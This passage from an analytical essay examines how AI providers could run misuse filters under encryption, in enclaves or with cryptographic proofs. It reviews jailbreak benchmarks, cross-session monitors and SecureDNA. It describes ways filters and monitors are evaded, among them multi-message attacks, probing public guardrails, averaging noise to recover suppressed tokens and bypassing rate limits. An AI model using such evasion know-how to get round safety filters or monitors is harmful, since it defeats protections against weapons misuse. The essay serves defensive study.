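The enclave also helps the provider enforce its filter. The provider can encrypt the main model's weights and release the key only to an enclave with an approved measurement. If every approved program includes the filter, someone who steals the encrypted weights or runs the data centre can't use them to run the model without the filter.

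### Bringing graphics processors into the enclave

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), separate chips with their own memory, which an enclave in the main processor doesn't automatically cover. Some GPUs, starting with NVIDIA's H100, can form their own enclave. The two chips then encrypt everything they send each other, and the customer can check an attestation from both. With a GPU that lacks this feature, the most an operator can do is attach it to the main processor's enclave so that no other software can reach it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this is "not airtight", because data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

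*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, measured how much an enclave slows down a model on an H100. The GPU calculates as fast as usual, but encrypting the traffic between the chips takes time. This affects small models most, because the GPU finishes each piece of work quickly and needs new instructions more often. Averaged over different loads, a model with 3 billion parameters handled 22% fewer queries per second in the enclave, while one with 32 billion handled 0.3% fewer. The slowdown grew considerably when the GPU handled 32 or more requests at once, which is rare in chat but common in large offline jobs. Checking the attestations added two to six seconds at the start of each chat.

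Misuse classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect, so the enclave should slow them down more. They also do much less of the work. Suppose a filter needs 3% as much computing as the main model, and the enclave adds 22% to the filter's cost and 0.3% to the main model's. The total rises by

(3 × 0.22 + 100 × 0.003) / 103 ≈ 0.9%.

A probe like Anthropic's should suffer even less, since it works on activations that are already on the GPU.

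The most capable models don't fit on one GPU. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so the enclave must span several GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes newer GPUs that can encrypt the links among up to eight GPUs and run at up to 98% of normal speed. NVIDIA sells these chips and ran the tests itself, but the figure is consistent with what Biderman and colleagues found for larger models. Their system was a prototype on Microsoft's cloud, and its users still had to trust Microsoft because they couldn't inspect the company's virtual-machine software.

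### Anthropic's small loader

Some chips that run AI models don't fully support enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) proposes a design for those chips. Most of the software that serves Claude stays outside the trusted area. It can change often and handles prompts only in encrypted form. A small program called the loader, running in a separate virtual machine, decrypts the prompt, passes it to the chip and encrypts the result. A key server checks the loader's attestation before giving it any keys, and the loader runs only code that several Anthropic engineers have reviewed.

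If the loader works correctly, a flaw in the much larger program around it shouldn't expose anyone's text. But the text is also readable on another server, which decrypts each prompt earlier to split it into tokens and would need equal protection. Anthropic also relies on the cloud company to secure the building and the hypervisor, because the connection between the loader and the chip lacks full hardware protection. Customers still have to trust Anthropic, because its own engineers approve the code. Anthropic is exploring whether outside parties could check the code and run their own key servers.

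Anthropic mentions that the loader could require a signature from a safety classifier before it runs the model, which would make the filter harder to bypass. Anthropic doesn't explain how this would work, but the classifier could sign a hash of each prompt it approves, and the loader could reject any prompt without a valid signature. That might have prevented the eleven-month failure of the biology filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because switching off the classifier would have stopped the model from answering, and someone would have noticed within minutes.

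### Proving that a filter ran

Customers of a large provider can usually assume that its filter is running, because the provider has its own reasons to want one. But a stranger who puts an AI agent online may advertise a safety filter and never run it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets such a developer prove that the filter ran without revealing how the agent works (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*).

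The developer loads an enclave with a publicly available guardrail and a program that controls the agent's inputs and outputs. The hardware measures both. The developer then adds the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. For each answer, the enclave signs an attestation containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer. Users can compare the measurement with the public code and the hash with the conversation on their screen. If the developer edits the answer afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

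Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an Amazon enclave. They used two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which detects unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web.

| Task | In the enclave | Outside | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Writing an answer, safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
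| Writing an answer, factual test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Creating an attestation took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking one took five. These delays are tolerable in a chat. The enclave also needed a larger rented computer, which cost about $138 for 30 days instead of $7.50. That increase is large for a hobbyist but minor for a company.

To test the proof, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. The check detected all 210 changes. This is reassuring about the software, but a hash should change whenever its input does, so even one miss would have meant a bug. The tests did not include any attempt to break into the enclave itself.

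The timings are limited evidence about how a sealed misuse filter would perform, because Llama Guard 3 did not run in the enclave. The program inside sent each text to an outside service that ran the model, and it reached the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, in the same way. The extra time came from encryption and routing network traffic out of the enclave. The measurements also varied a lot. For Llama Guard, the standard deviation was over 200 milliseconds, more than the difference between the two averages. The figures from Biderman and colleagues are a better guide to the overhead of running a classifier inside the enclave.

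The system would not give the vaccine company any privacy either. Jin and colleagues assume that the developer can read the prompts, since the developer normally relays the conversation, and the outside services can read them too.

Llama Guard 3 also caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe content, yet its attestation is just as valid as one for a good filter. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also look for ways around it and then present genuine attestations alongside harmful answers. Jin and colleagues therefore say that developers should not advertise the attestation as proof of safety. They suggest that users accept it only for guardrails that the wider community has tested and considers good.

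An enclave could also help test how well a filter works. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a scheme in which a developer encrypts a model and an auditor encrypts a set of test questions, both with the enclave's key. The enclave runs the test and publishes the results along with hashes of the model and the test. Users can later send encrypted prompts to a model with the same hash. The scheme tests whole models, but a biology filter could go through the same process. The auditor could measure the filter's recall on dangerous questions without sharing them, and the provider could keep the filter secret.

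### Private services in use

Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services for the public in enclaves, as *private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports. These are Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Private Processing for Meta's WhatsApp. Gloria Z compares them with the service of a smaller company, Tinfoil, which advertises that customers' data travels encrypted all the way to the GPU. All four work in much the same way. The user's app checks an attestation and opens an encrypted channel into the enclave, and the company publishes code or logs for outsiders to inspect.

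These comparisons explain privacy much more fully than filtering. Gloria Z doesn't describe how any of the four services blocks requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse monitoring among the things users of such services must still trust. That trust matters because a monitor that read prompts outside the enclave would defeat the enclave's purpose. The services show that private AI is practical for the general public, but they are weak evidence that a filter for dangerous biology works well in an enclave.

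The value of a sealed filter also depends on whether people can run the model without it. Smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice have made enclaves a selling point, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). NEAR AI uses its enclaves to serve another company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash. If an attacker can download a model and run it at home, a filter on one company's copy only makes misuse less convenient. A filter can prevent more misuse of a model like Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, which people can use only through the provider or its partners.

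The companies behind such models have been slower to adopt enclaves. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon rented out enclaves but did not let customers use them to send requests to Gemini or the models on Amazon Bedrock. It found no documented service of this kind from OpenAI or Anthropic, and estimated that companies could offer one within two or three years if a regulator required it.

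Some companies have moved faster. The same month, the Canadian company Cohere added enclaves to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer its own copy of the model. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model so that auditors can confirm it doesn't record or leak data. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI presented Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September, about two months before the alpha test began.

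When the test began, OpenAI had not said how the system works, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, so outsiders can't yet tell where its filters run. To keep its privacy promise, OpenAI would have to run the classifiers inside the enclave, including the "safety reasoner", which needs its own GPU capacity. OpenAI offers Private Inference alongside Private Safety Processing, whose automated review would also need an enclave. OpenAI evidently intends to connect the two, because a job advertisement for its private-computing team lists integration with "safety and integrity infrastructure" among the duties.

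### Proving privacy and filtering at once

Gloria Z's essay makes the most ambitious case for enclaves. Gloria Z wrote it in June 2026 during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but does not speak for MIRI. The essay argues that preventing misuse doesn't require anyone to collect conversations. Regulators can instead set rules for the process and require every request to pass through an approved filter. This is a reply to some people concerned about AI safety, who would ban private AI services because nobody could monitor them.

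The argument depends on one attestation covering the whole program. A customer can use it to confirm that the program doesn't send conversations to the provider, and an auditor can use it to confirm that the program doesn't answer unfiltered requests. Neither has to see a conversation. Ordinarily, an auditor who wants to know whether the filter is running has to trust the provider's records or ask to see some of its traffic.

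Gloria Z extends this to other safeguards. A flagged conversation could go to a second sealed system, which would decide how to handle it under its own privacy rules. The enclave could also accept a signed permit instead of a name. The provider might vet the vaccine company once and issue it a permit, and the enclave would then apply the looser biology filter to anyone who presents it. The provider would know it had approved the company, but not what the company asked.

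Companies are already building enclaves and publishing code because customers will pay for privacy. Regulators could reuse that work, which should be easier than persuading companies to build an inspection system that earns them nothing.

The central claim seems right to me as a matter of logic, since nothing prevents one program from having both properties.

An attestation covers only one enclave and doesn't show what else the provider runs. As Gloria Z acknowledges, the operator could run a second copy of the model on the same machine with no filter. This doesn't affect a customer who sends text only to the attested copy, but it matters to a regulator who wants to know that nobody can use the model unfiltered.

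Independent key servers, which Anthropic is considering for privacy, could narrow this gap. If an outside body held the key to the model's weights, it could refuse to release the key to any program that lacks the filter. The provider would still have the unencrypted weights from training unless it deleted them or also trained the model in an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss both options as protection against theft. Everyone would also have to trust the chip manufacturers, whose keys make the attestations believable. Gloria Z considers this reliance on manufacturers the biggest unsolved problem.

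## The case for filtering encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption doesn't require the customer to trust the company that made the chip, as an enclave does, because the text stays encrypted while it is on the provider's servers and only the customer has the key. The provider runs the filter and the model on the encrypted text and sends back an encrypted result.

### Calculating with hidden numbers

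A toy scheme shows how this can work. The customer picks a secret number, here 1,001. To encrypt a digit, it adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,001:

- 3 becomes 3 + (2 × 10) + (5 × 1,001) = 5,028.
- 2 becomes 2 + (1 × 10) + (7 × 1,001) = 7,019.

The provider sees only 5,028 and 7,019. It adds them and returns 12,047. The customer divides this by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 35. The last digit of the remainder is 5, which is 3 + 2. If the provider multiplies the two numbers instead, it returns 35,291,532. The remainder is then 276, and its last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2.

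The random multiples of 10 hide the digits, but they grow with every multiplication. If the provider multiplies the product by 5,028 again, the hidden part outgrows 1,001 and the customer reads 2 instead of 8, the last digit of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. Real schemes have the same problem, so they allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row, called levels, before the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers. This step, called bootstrapping, works without decrypting anything but takes a lot of computing.

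Most recent work on encrypted language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which handles decimals and packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted message, but gives slightly inexact results. Min and colleagues, whose filter hides even its own decision from the provider, pack 32,768 numbers into each message and have 17 levels between refreshes.

### Why comparisons cost so much

A filter has to compare its score with a threshold, which a program normally does with an "if" statement. A server that can't read the score can't choose a branch. It can only add and multiply, so it needs a polynomial that is close to 1 for positive numbers and close to −1 for negative ones.

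A simple one is (3x − x³) / 2, applied repeatedly. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.15, then 0.22, and after eight rounds 0.998. Starting from −0.1, it gives −0.998 after eight rounds. Each round takes at least two multiplications in a row, so eight rounds use at least 16 of the 17 levels. A score of 0.001, which is much closer to the threshold, needs about 20 rounds.

Min and colleagues use three longer polynomials, of degree 15, 27 and 29, and feed the result of each into the next. This takes at least 14 multiplications in a row and separates scores much more sharply, but a score very close to the threshold can still end up between −1 and 1.

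The language model itself contains many steps of this kind, such as exponentials, divisions and square roots. A polynomial approximates them well only over a limited range of inputs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound under which doubling the range doubles the polynomial degree that guarantees a given accuracy. A few unusually large activations can therefore slow down the whole computation, so engineers rotate the model's weights in advance to spread those values out.

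The polynomials take little time to evaluate. They slow the model mainly by using up levels, which bootstrapping must restore. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) measured 3.02 seconds of GPU time per layer for each new token of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Bootstrapping took 1.78 seconds of that, and the nonlinear steps took about 0.05. With 32 layers, each token takes 1.61 minutes, so an answer of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, would take more than five hours.

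Reading a prompt is faster per token because the server can process all its tokens together. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on a 128-token input in 366 seconds on one NVIDIA H100, four and a half times faster than an earlier method on the same hardware. Replacing the nonlinear steps with polynomials barely changed the model's predictions when they ran it unencrypted. Their draft leaves the corresponding figure for the fully encrypted model blank.

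### A gate the provider can't see

Min and colleagues start from a problem that most research on encrypted models had ignored. If the provider can't read prompts, a customer can send jailbreaks without the provider ever finding out. Their answer, HE-Guardrail, handles a request as follows:

1. The customer encrypts the prompt and keeps the key.
2. The server runs a guardrail on the encrypted prompt, or on the model's encrypted internal signals, and gets an encrypted score p. A higher score means a safer request.
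3. It compares p with a threshold δ, using the polynomial in place of the sign function: g = (1 + sign(p − δ)) / 2. The gate g is close to 1 for a safe request and close to 0 for a harmful one.
4. The model writes its answer, Y, still under encryption. The server also has a fixed refusal, R, ready.
5. The server computes Z = gY + (1 − g)R + noise and returns it.
6. The customer decrypts Z and finds either the answer or the refusal.

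The server performs the same operations whether it answers or refuses a request, so its operator doesn't learn the prompt, the answer or whether the request was refused. A refusal also takes as much computing as an answer, because the server can't detect a refusal and stop early.

The noise in step 5 is there because g is never exactly 0. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. The model represents its chosen token as a list with a 1 in that token's position, so Y = (1, 0, 0, 0), and the refusal is R = (0, 0, 0, 1). If the polynomial gives −0.98 where it should give −1, then g = 0.01 and the blend is

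0.01 × Y + 0.99 × R = (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99).

Ordinary software picks the largest number and displays the refusal. But an attacker who reads the raw list sees 0.01 in the first position and knows which token the filter suppressed. An attacker who repeated this for every token would recover the whole answer.

The server therefore adds fresh random numbers, multiplied by 1 − g. If those numbers are (0.12, −0.08, 0.15, −0.05), the customer receives about (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The refusal is still by far the largest value, but the trace of 0.01 is hidden by the noise. The third value is now larger than the first, so a customer looking for the trace would be more likely to suspect the third. When the filter allows a request, 1 − g is close to 0, so the noise almost vanishes and the answer arrives intact.

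An attacker might try to average the noise away by sending the same prompt many times. If the noise is typically around 0.1, averaging 10,000 replies would shrink it to about 0.001, and a trace of 0.01 would stand out. The real trace should usually be far smaller than in this example, and 10,000 encrypted replies would take an enormous amount of computing. Still, the provider couldn't see that the prompts were identical.

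### How well the three guardrails worked

Min and colleagues protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three existing guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a separate language model that classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. JBShield blocks a prompt only if the model's activations at the prompt's last token point both in a direction typical of toxic requests and in one typical of jailbreaks. GradSafe computes how the model's weights would have to change to make it comply with the prompt, and checks whether these changes resemble those for known unsafe prompts.

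The tests used 2,215 jailbreak prompts or conversations from six families of attack, along with 1,805 harmless prompts.

| | No guardrail | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 11.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Attacks the guardrail let through | all | 38.7% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Harmless prompts let through | all | 98.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Extra memory | none | 140 GiB | 5 GiB | 110 GiB |
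| Extra waiting time | none | none | none | none |

The attack figures are averages over the six families. The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as their ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases, so the weak results come from the guardrails rather than the encryption. JBShield blocked nearly a quarter of the attacks but prevented no successful ones, because the model would have refused those prompts anyway. Llama Guard did much better against one family of automatically optimised prompts, reducing their success rate from 13% to 2%. All three guardrails let through more than 98% of attacks spread over several messages.

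Llama Guard's false alarms are a bigger obstacle to using it at scale. It refused 1.4% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2.2% of prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, whereas Anthropic's production filter refuses about 0.05% of live traffic. Also, the attacks were general jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well an encrypted filter would recognise dangerous virology or exploit development.

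The guardrails added no waiting time because they ran on a second graphics processor and finished while the model was still writing its 200 tokens. Finishing in time is easier when the model is very slow, and Min and colleagues report only the added time, not the total time.

Running Llama Guard separately took up most of a second processor's memory. Llama Guard can instead share the encrypted messages that the main model already uses. This takes no extra memory, but it cuts the number of requests the server can handle at once from 16 to eight.

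### Output filters and cascades

HE-Guardrail does not check the model's answer. Min and colleagues left out output filters because these can start only when the answer is complete and so add directly to the waiting time. A harmless-looking prompt that leads the model to write something dangerous therefore gets through. Without output filters, the system also can't use the exchange classifier, which more than halved the rate of serious breaches in Anthropic's attack tests.

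The extra wait might be acceptable, though. Writing 128 tokens takes almost three and a half hours at the speed Yu and colleagues measured. A filter of similar size could read those tokens in about six minutes at the speed Fan and colleagues measured, adding about 3% to the wait. The two systems ran on different setups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that waiting time is a poor reason to give up output filtering.

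Cascades are harder to adapt to encryption because the provider can't tell which exchanges are suspicious, so the second classifier has to run on all of them. In the earlier invented example, the cascade's total computation would rise from 3.5% to 51% of the main model's. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model has the same problem. The weaker model's answer could replace R in the formula, but the server would have to run both models for every request.

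A linear probe suits encryption well because it only multiplies and adds, which the server can do easily on encrypted data, and needs a single comparison at the end. JBShield needs so little extra memory because it works similarly. A provider that wanted an encrypted filter might do best to use a good probe with no second stage and accept the additional false alarms.

### Splitting the text between companies

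Secure multiparty computation hides the text by dividing it among several servers. To share the number 7 between two servers, the customer might send 62 to one and 45 to the other. These add up to 107, and only the last two digits, 07, count. Each share looks random by itself. The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply or compare them.

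Here too, comparisons and other nonlinear steps account for most of the remaining overhead, according to Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) in *FuseFSS*. They replaced the hand-built procedures for these steps with a common one and made inference 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the previous best system of its kind. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first such system to run a model with 7 billion parameters used three servers and took about five minutes per token, and that waiting times for such methods are orders of magnitude longer than normal.

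Privacy depends on the servers' operators not pooling their shares, so an AI provider would need a partner that customers trust never to collude with it. In the setting that Ma and colleagues study, both servers also normally know the model's weights. OpenAI or Anthropic would be unlikely to give those to another company, so they would have to split the weights into secret shares too, which adds work.

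One advantage of multiparty computation for misuse filtering is that the servers could combine only their shares of the flag, so the provider would learn that a request was dangerous without seeing it. In HE-Guardrail, only the customer has the key. The provider could ask the customer to decrypt the gate and report it, but a customer trying to make a weapon would report a 1 whatever its value.

### Proving what the filter did

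A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret inputs. It doesn't stop the company doing the calculation from reading the text, but it could replace the attestation from an enclave. A provider could publish a fingerprint of its filter's weights and then prove that this exact filter produced the verdict on a customer's request, so the customer wouldn't have to trust a chip.

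*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) produces a proof covering every token of an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. A provider with 10 million such requests a day would pay $640,000 daily, though most filters are smaller than this model and the provider could choose to prove only a random sample of requests. Because the proofs are not zero-knowledge, each one reveals a little about the model's weights. About 20,000 proofs are enough to expose a secret model, so Solberg intends them for open models.

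Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret. According to Solberg, it handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and produces a proof of about 19 megabytes per request. By default each proof covers a single token. That is enough for a filter such as Llama Guard, which needs only one token to output "safe" or "unsafe", but it would be a serious limitation for a chatbot's answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an older system, zkLLM, and found that it took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

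| Method | Who can't read the prompt | What customers must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The provider | The provider runs the agreed program | 1.6 minutes per token, 8 billion parameters |
| Multiparty computation | Each server's operator alone | The operators don't pool their shares | About 5 minutes per token, 7 billion parameters |
| Proof of the calculation | Nobody at the provider is shut out | The provider keeps the text private | 41 to 50 times the calculation, 32 billion parameters |

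### SecureDNA

Biologists already use one filter that works on hidden data. Companies that make custom DNA need to check orders for parts of dangerous viruses or toxins. Customers want to keep their sequences secret, and the list of hazards should stay secret too, because it would help anyone trying to evade the check. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free screening service that keeps both secret.

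The DNA company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, for example of 30 or 42 DNA letters. It then turns each piece into a code with the help of separate key servers, which never see the piece. Small numbers show the principle, keeping only the remainder after division by 23 at every step. Suppose a piece corresponds to 4 and the key servers' secret key is 5:

1. The company disguises the 4 by raising it to a random power, 3. The result is 64, which leaves 18.
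2. The key servers raise 18 to the power of 5, which leaves 3, and return it.
3. The company removes the disguise by raising 3 to the power of 4, which undoes step 1 in this arithmetic. The result is 81, which leaves 12.

Raising 4 directly to the power of 5 also leaves 12, so the company has the correct code. It has not learned the key, and the key servers have seen only the disguised 18. The company sends the 12 to a database of codes for known hazards, which reports any match. Several key servers each hold part of the key, and a set number of them must cooperate to make a code. They also limit how many codes a company can request, because a company with unlimited requests could try every possible piece and reconstruct the list of hazards.

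Baum and colleagues ran a prototype of the system that could screen 10 billion DNA letters a year for about $8,000, and a typical check finished faster than most web pages load. They tested it on more than 150,000 real orders for genes and shorter pieces of DNA. It denied 0.41% of the genes, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. NIST, the US standards institute, has run monthly screening tests with SecureDNA and two other organisations since August 2025. Each test set contains 1,000 sequences, including 200 known hazards and 200 known to be harmless.

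This works because the filter only has to recognise identical strings. A hazard has a known sequence, and biologists can list many of its working variants in advance. Identical pieces always give the same code, so the database can find matches by comparing codes alone. Text has no such list, because an attacker can ask how to grow a virus in thousands of ways, and changing one letter of the question would change its code completely. The vaccine company might also ask in the same words as the attacker. A filter for text therefore has to judge meaning, which takes a language model with all its nonlinear steps.

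SecureDNA also hides less than HE-Guardrail does. The company that makes the DNA reads the order, learns the screening result and can refuse the order. The order is hidden only from the outside screening service, which still records how many hazards each company's orders match so that it can spot unusual patterns. The equivalent for AI would be a provider that reads every prompt and checks it against an outside body's secret list. That could be useful for DNA sequences in prompts and answers, but it would not keep the vaccine company's research from the provider.

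SecureDNA had ordinary design mistakes even though its cryptography was sound. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that its servers never confirmed who was contacting them. An attacker who got a DNA company to connect to a malicious or compromised server could impersonate that company and bypass the limit on requests. Version 1.1.0 fixed this. SecureDNA's developers told Sherman and colleagues that they also rely on monitoring to detect and stop such behaviour, but their published description doesn't mention this monitoring.

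An attacker can avoid the system by buying a DNA synthesiser for less than $50,000 or ordering from a company that doesn't screen. Only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. AI is also weakening screening. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, warn that protein-design tools open new ways to make genes for hazardous proteins, and Baum and colleagues expect newly designed sequences to gradually undermine list-based screening.

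### What the provider gives up

Of the four arrangements, HE-Guardrail comes closest to complete privacy. The provider cannot read the content it stores or processes, and it never learns the filter's decision. A thief or a court could get only encrypted text from the provider. This privacy depends on the mathematics of the encryption and on the customer keeping its key safe. Min and colleagues also assume that the server runs the agreed program.

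In exchange for this privacy, the provider can't act on what it would normally learn from a flag. It can't suspend an account after a hundred attempts to get instructions for a weapon or warn a bank that someone is using its stolen key. It also can't count refusals, so it can't stop an attacker from trying hundreds of variations of a prompt until one gets through. Min and colleagues acknowledge the related problem of attacks spread over several messages, which the provider can't catch by having a person read the conversation.

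For now, slowness protects against such persistence. At more than five hours per answer, 300 tries would take about 1,600 hours of computing. As encryption methods get faster, that protection will shrink and the missing flags will become a bigger problem.

The models researchers have run this way so far are also small, and anybody can download them and use them without a filter. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would need about 20 minutes per token. A provider could offer encryption only on models too weak to help an attacker much, where it has less need to know about attempts at misuse. The vaccine company would then have almost complete secrecy, but probably not a model good enough to explain why its virus grows poorly.

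## Does detection need memory across requests?

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some misuse is visible only when many requests are read together. A person can split harmful work into harmless-looking requests, or retry a refused one until some version succeeds. The disagreement is over whether catching such misuse requires stored text and, if so, who has to hold it and for how long.

Anthropic defended its 30-day rule on these grounds, while OpenAI argued that the text could stay with the customer. Both companies have now built customer-held systems, which differ mainly in how much they keep. Anthropic's keeps every exchange, while OpenAI's keeps only those that are referred or sampled.

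### Memory within one conversation

Chat software normally sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so a filter can read the whole conversation even if the provider deletes everything between requests.

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) uses this in a filter that sits between the customer's software and the model. The filter scores each message from 0 to 1 for suspicious phrases and blocks a conversation whose combined score reaches 0.7. The combined score is the highest message score plus 0.45 times the share of messages that scored above zero, plus bonuses for patterns such as rising scores. Four messages at 0.5 therefore give at least 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, whereas an average would stay at 0.5 however many such messages were sent. The filter caught 90.8% of 588 attacks, most of them assembled from known jailbreak phrases, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless conversations.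 It caught none of the attacks in two other collections, because they used innocuous language throughout and their messages scored zero.

In biology, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BioShield*, compute a similar score:

R = αS + βH + λI

S is the harmfulness of the current prompt, H is the harmfulness of recent ones, and I is a language model's judgement of the user's intent. The other letters are weights. If R is too high, the system rewrites the prompt in more general terms or refuses it. In preliminary tests, 22.7% of multi-message attacks still succeeded. Das and colleagues give no figure for the same attacks without the system, so the tests don't show how much the history helps. Their harmfulness scale also rates questions about growing a pathogen 3 out of 5, and the vaccine company from the earlier sections would ask such questions all the time.

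A filter without memory can also do well, because an attacker who sends several messages gives it several chances to catch one. If those chances were independent, the biology filter by Quan and colleagues would need to catch only 72% of individual messages to reach its 97.8% detection rate by the third message, since 1 − 0.28³ ≈ 0.978.

Detecting misuse in time to stop it is harder than recognizing it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. Their preferred monitors separated harmful split tasks from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. All the monitors did poorly when a flag counted only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it carried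 out the overall goal, a median span of ten messages. Scanning stored records has the same problem, because a scan that runs hours later can identify an account but can't take back an answer or recover stolen data.

### Memory across conversations

The best evidence in biology comes from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They built a set of dangerous questions, including 50 in biology, that safe models refuse and weak models can't answer. They tested whether a detector could recognise the harmless-looking pieces of such questions. Classifying each prompt alone, Llama Guard 3 reached an AUC of only 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on similar examples.

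They next gave the detector a memory of up to 30 prompts per user, keeping the most suspicious from a total of 10 to 400. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, while Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. So the benefit depended heavily on whether the model could connect the prompts in memory. Keeping the latest prompts instead of the most suspicious ones failed when most of a user's traffic was harmless.

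Three studies from 2026 report attacks caught and false alarms:

| Study | What the memory holds | Caught without it | Caught with it | False alarms, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet* | A list of capabilities per user | 75 of 168 | 126 of 168 | 3 and 6 of 168 |
| Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* | The 50 most telling messages | 14 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 9 and 3 of 14 difficult harmless cases |
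| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* | Groups of similar requests from all accounts | 55% | 65.8% | 1.47% in both |

The whole numbers in the table match the percentages that Isak and Dressman report. Their system, Magnet, stores no text. After each conversation, a language model goes through a fixed list of capabilities, such as "credential capture form", and marks the ones that the AI's answers supplied. The system adds these marks to the user's list and flags the user once the list covers enough of a known attack. A rival design that kept the text of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 121 attacks with seven false alarms. Magnet caught 126, which is too close to rank the two, but the result suggests that a detector can track attacks across conversations without storing their text.

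Magnet was tested only on phishing and the assembly of an incendiary device, so its performance on biology is unknown. Some of the harmless histories came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which rarely resemble a penetration tester's. Magnet also can't recognise an attack unless experts have broken it down in advance.

Azarafrooz also gave the detector the full log of every conversation. It caught 13 of the 26 attacks, one fewer than a detector that judged each conversation separately, and flagged seven of the 14 difficult harmless cases. The logs fitted easily into the model's input, so the model had the evidence but missed it among the ordinary messages. A system can choose the 50 messages to keep as messages arrive, so it never has to store the rest. The test is small, though, and comes from a single author at a security company. The attacks were also rewritten to get past the detector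 that judges each conversation separately, which makes that detector look worse than it would against attackers who hadn't adapted to it.

The monitor by Brown and colleagues (2026) is the only one of the three that analyzes activity across accounts. It converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and groups requests with similar embeddings. When a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught about 11 percentage points more of the cyberattacks than an ordinary monitor with the same false-positive rate. Memory across sessions seems to explain the improvement, because the monitor flagged more attacks as related activity built up in other sessions, while within a single conversation its detection rate stopped rising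 after the first few thousand tokens.

Real traffic contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, and the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would also be hard to accept, because if errors were independent, a user with 100 harmless conversations would have a 77% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

### What a provider could keep instead of text

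A system has to read each request to answer it, so it can compute a smaller record of the request at that point and discard the text.

| What is kept | What it could catch | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of requests and refusals | Repeated attempts from one account | When and how heavily the account uses the model, and that it works near a forbidden subject |
| A running risk score | Persistent borderline requests | Roughly when sensitive work began and stopped |
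| Topic labels | Unusual combinations of subjects | The direction of a company's research |
| A list of capabilities | Known attacks assembled piece by piece | What the model has helped the user make |
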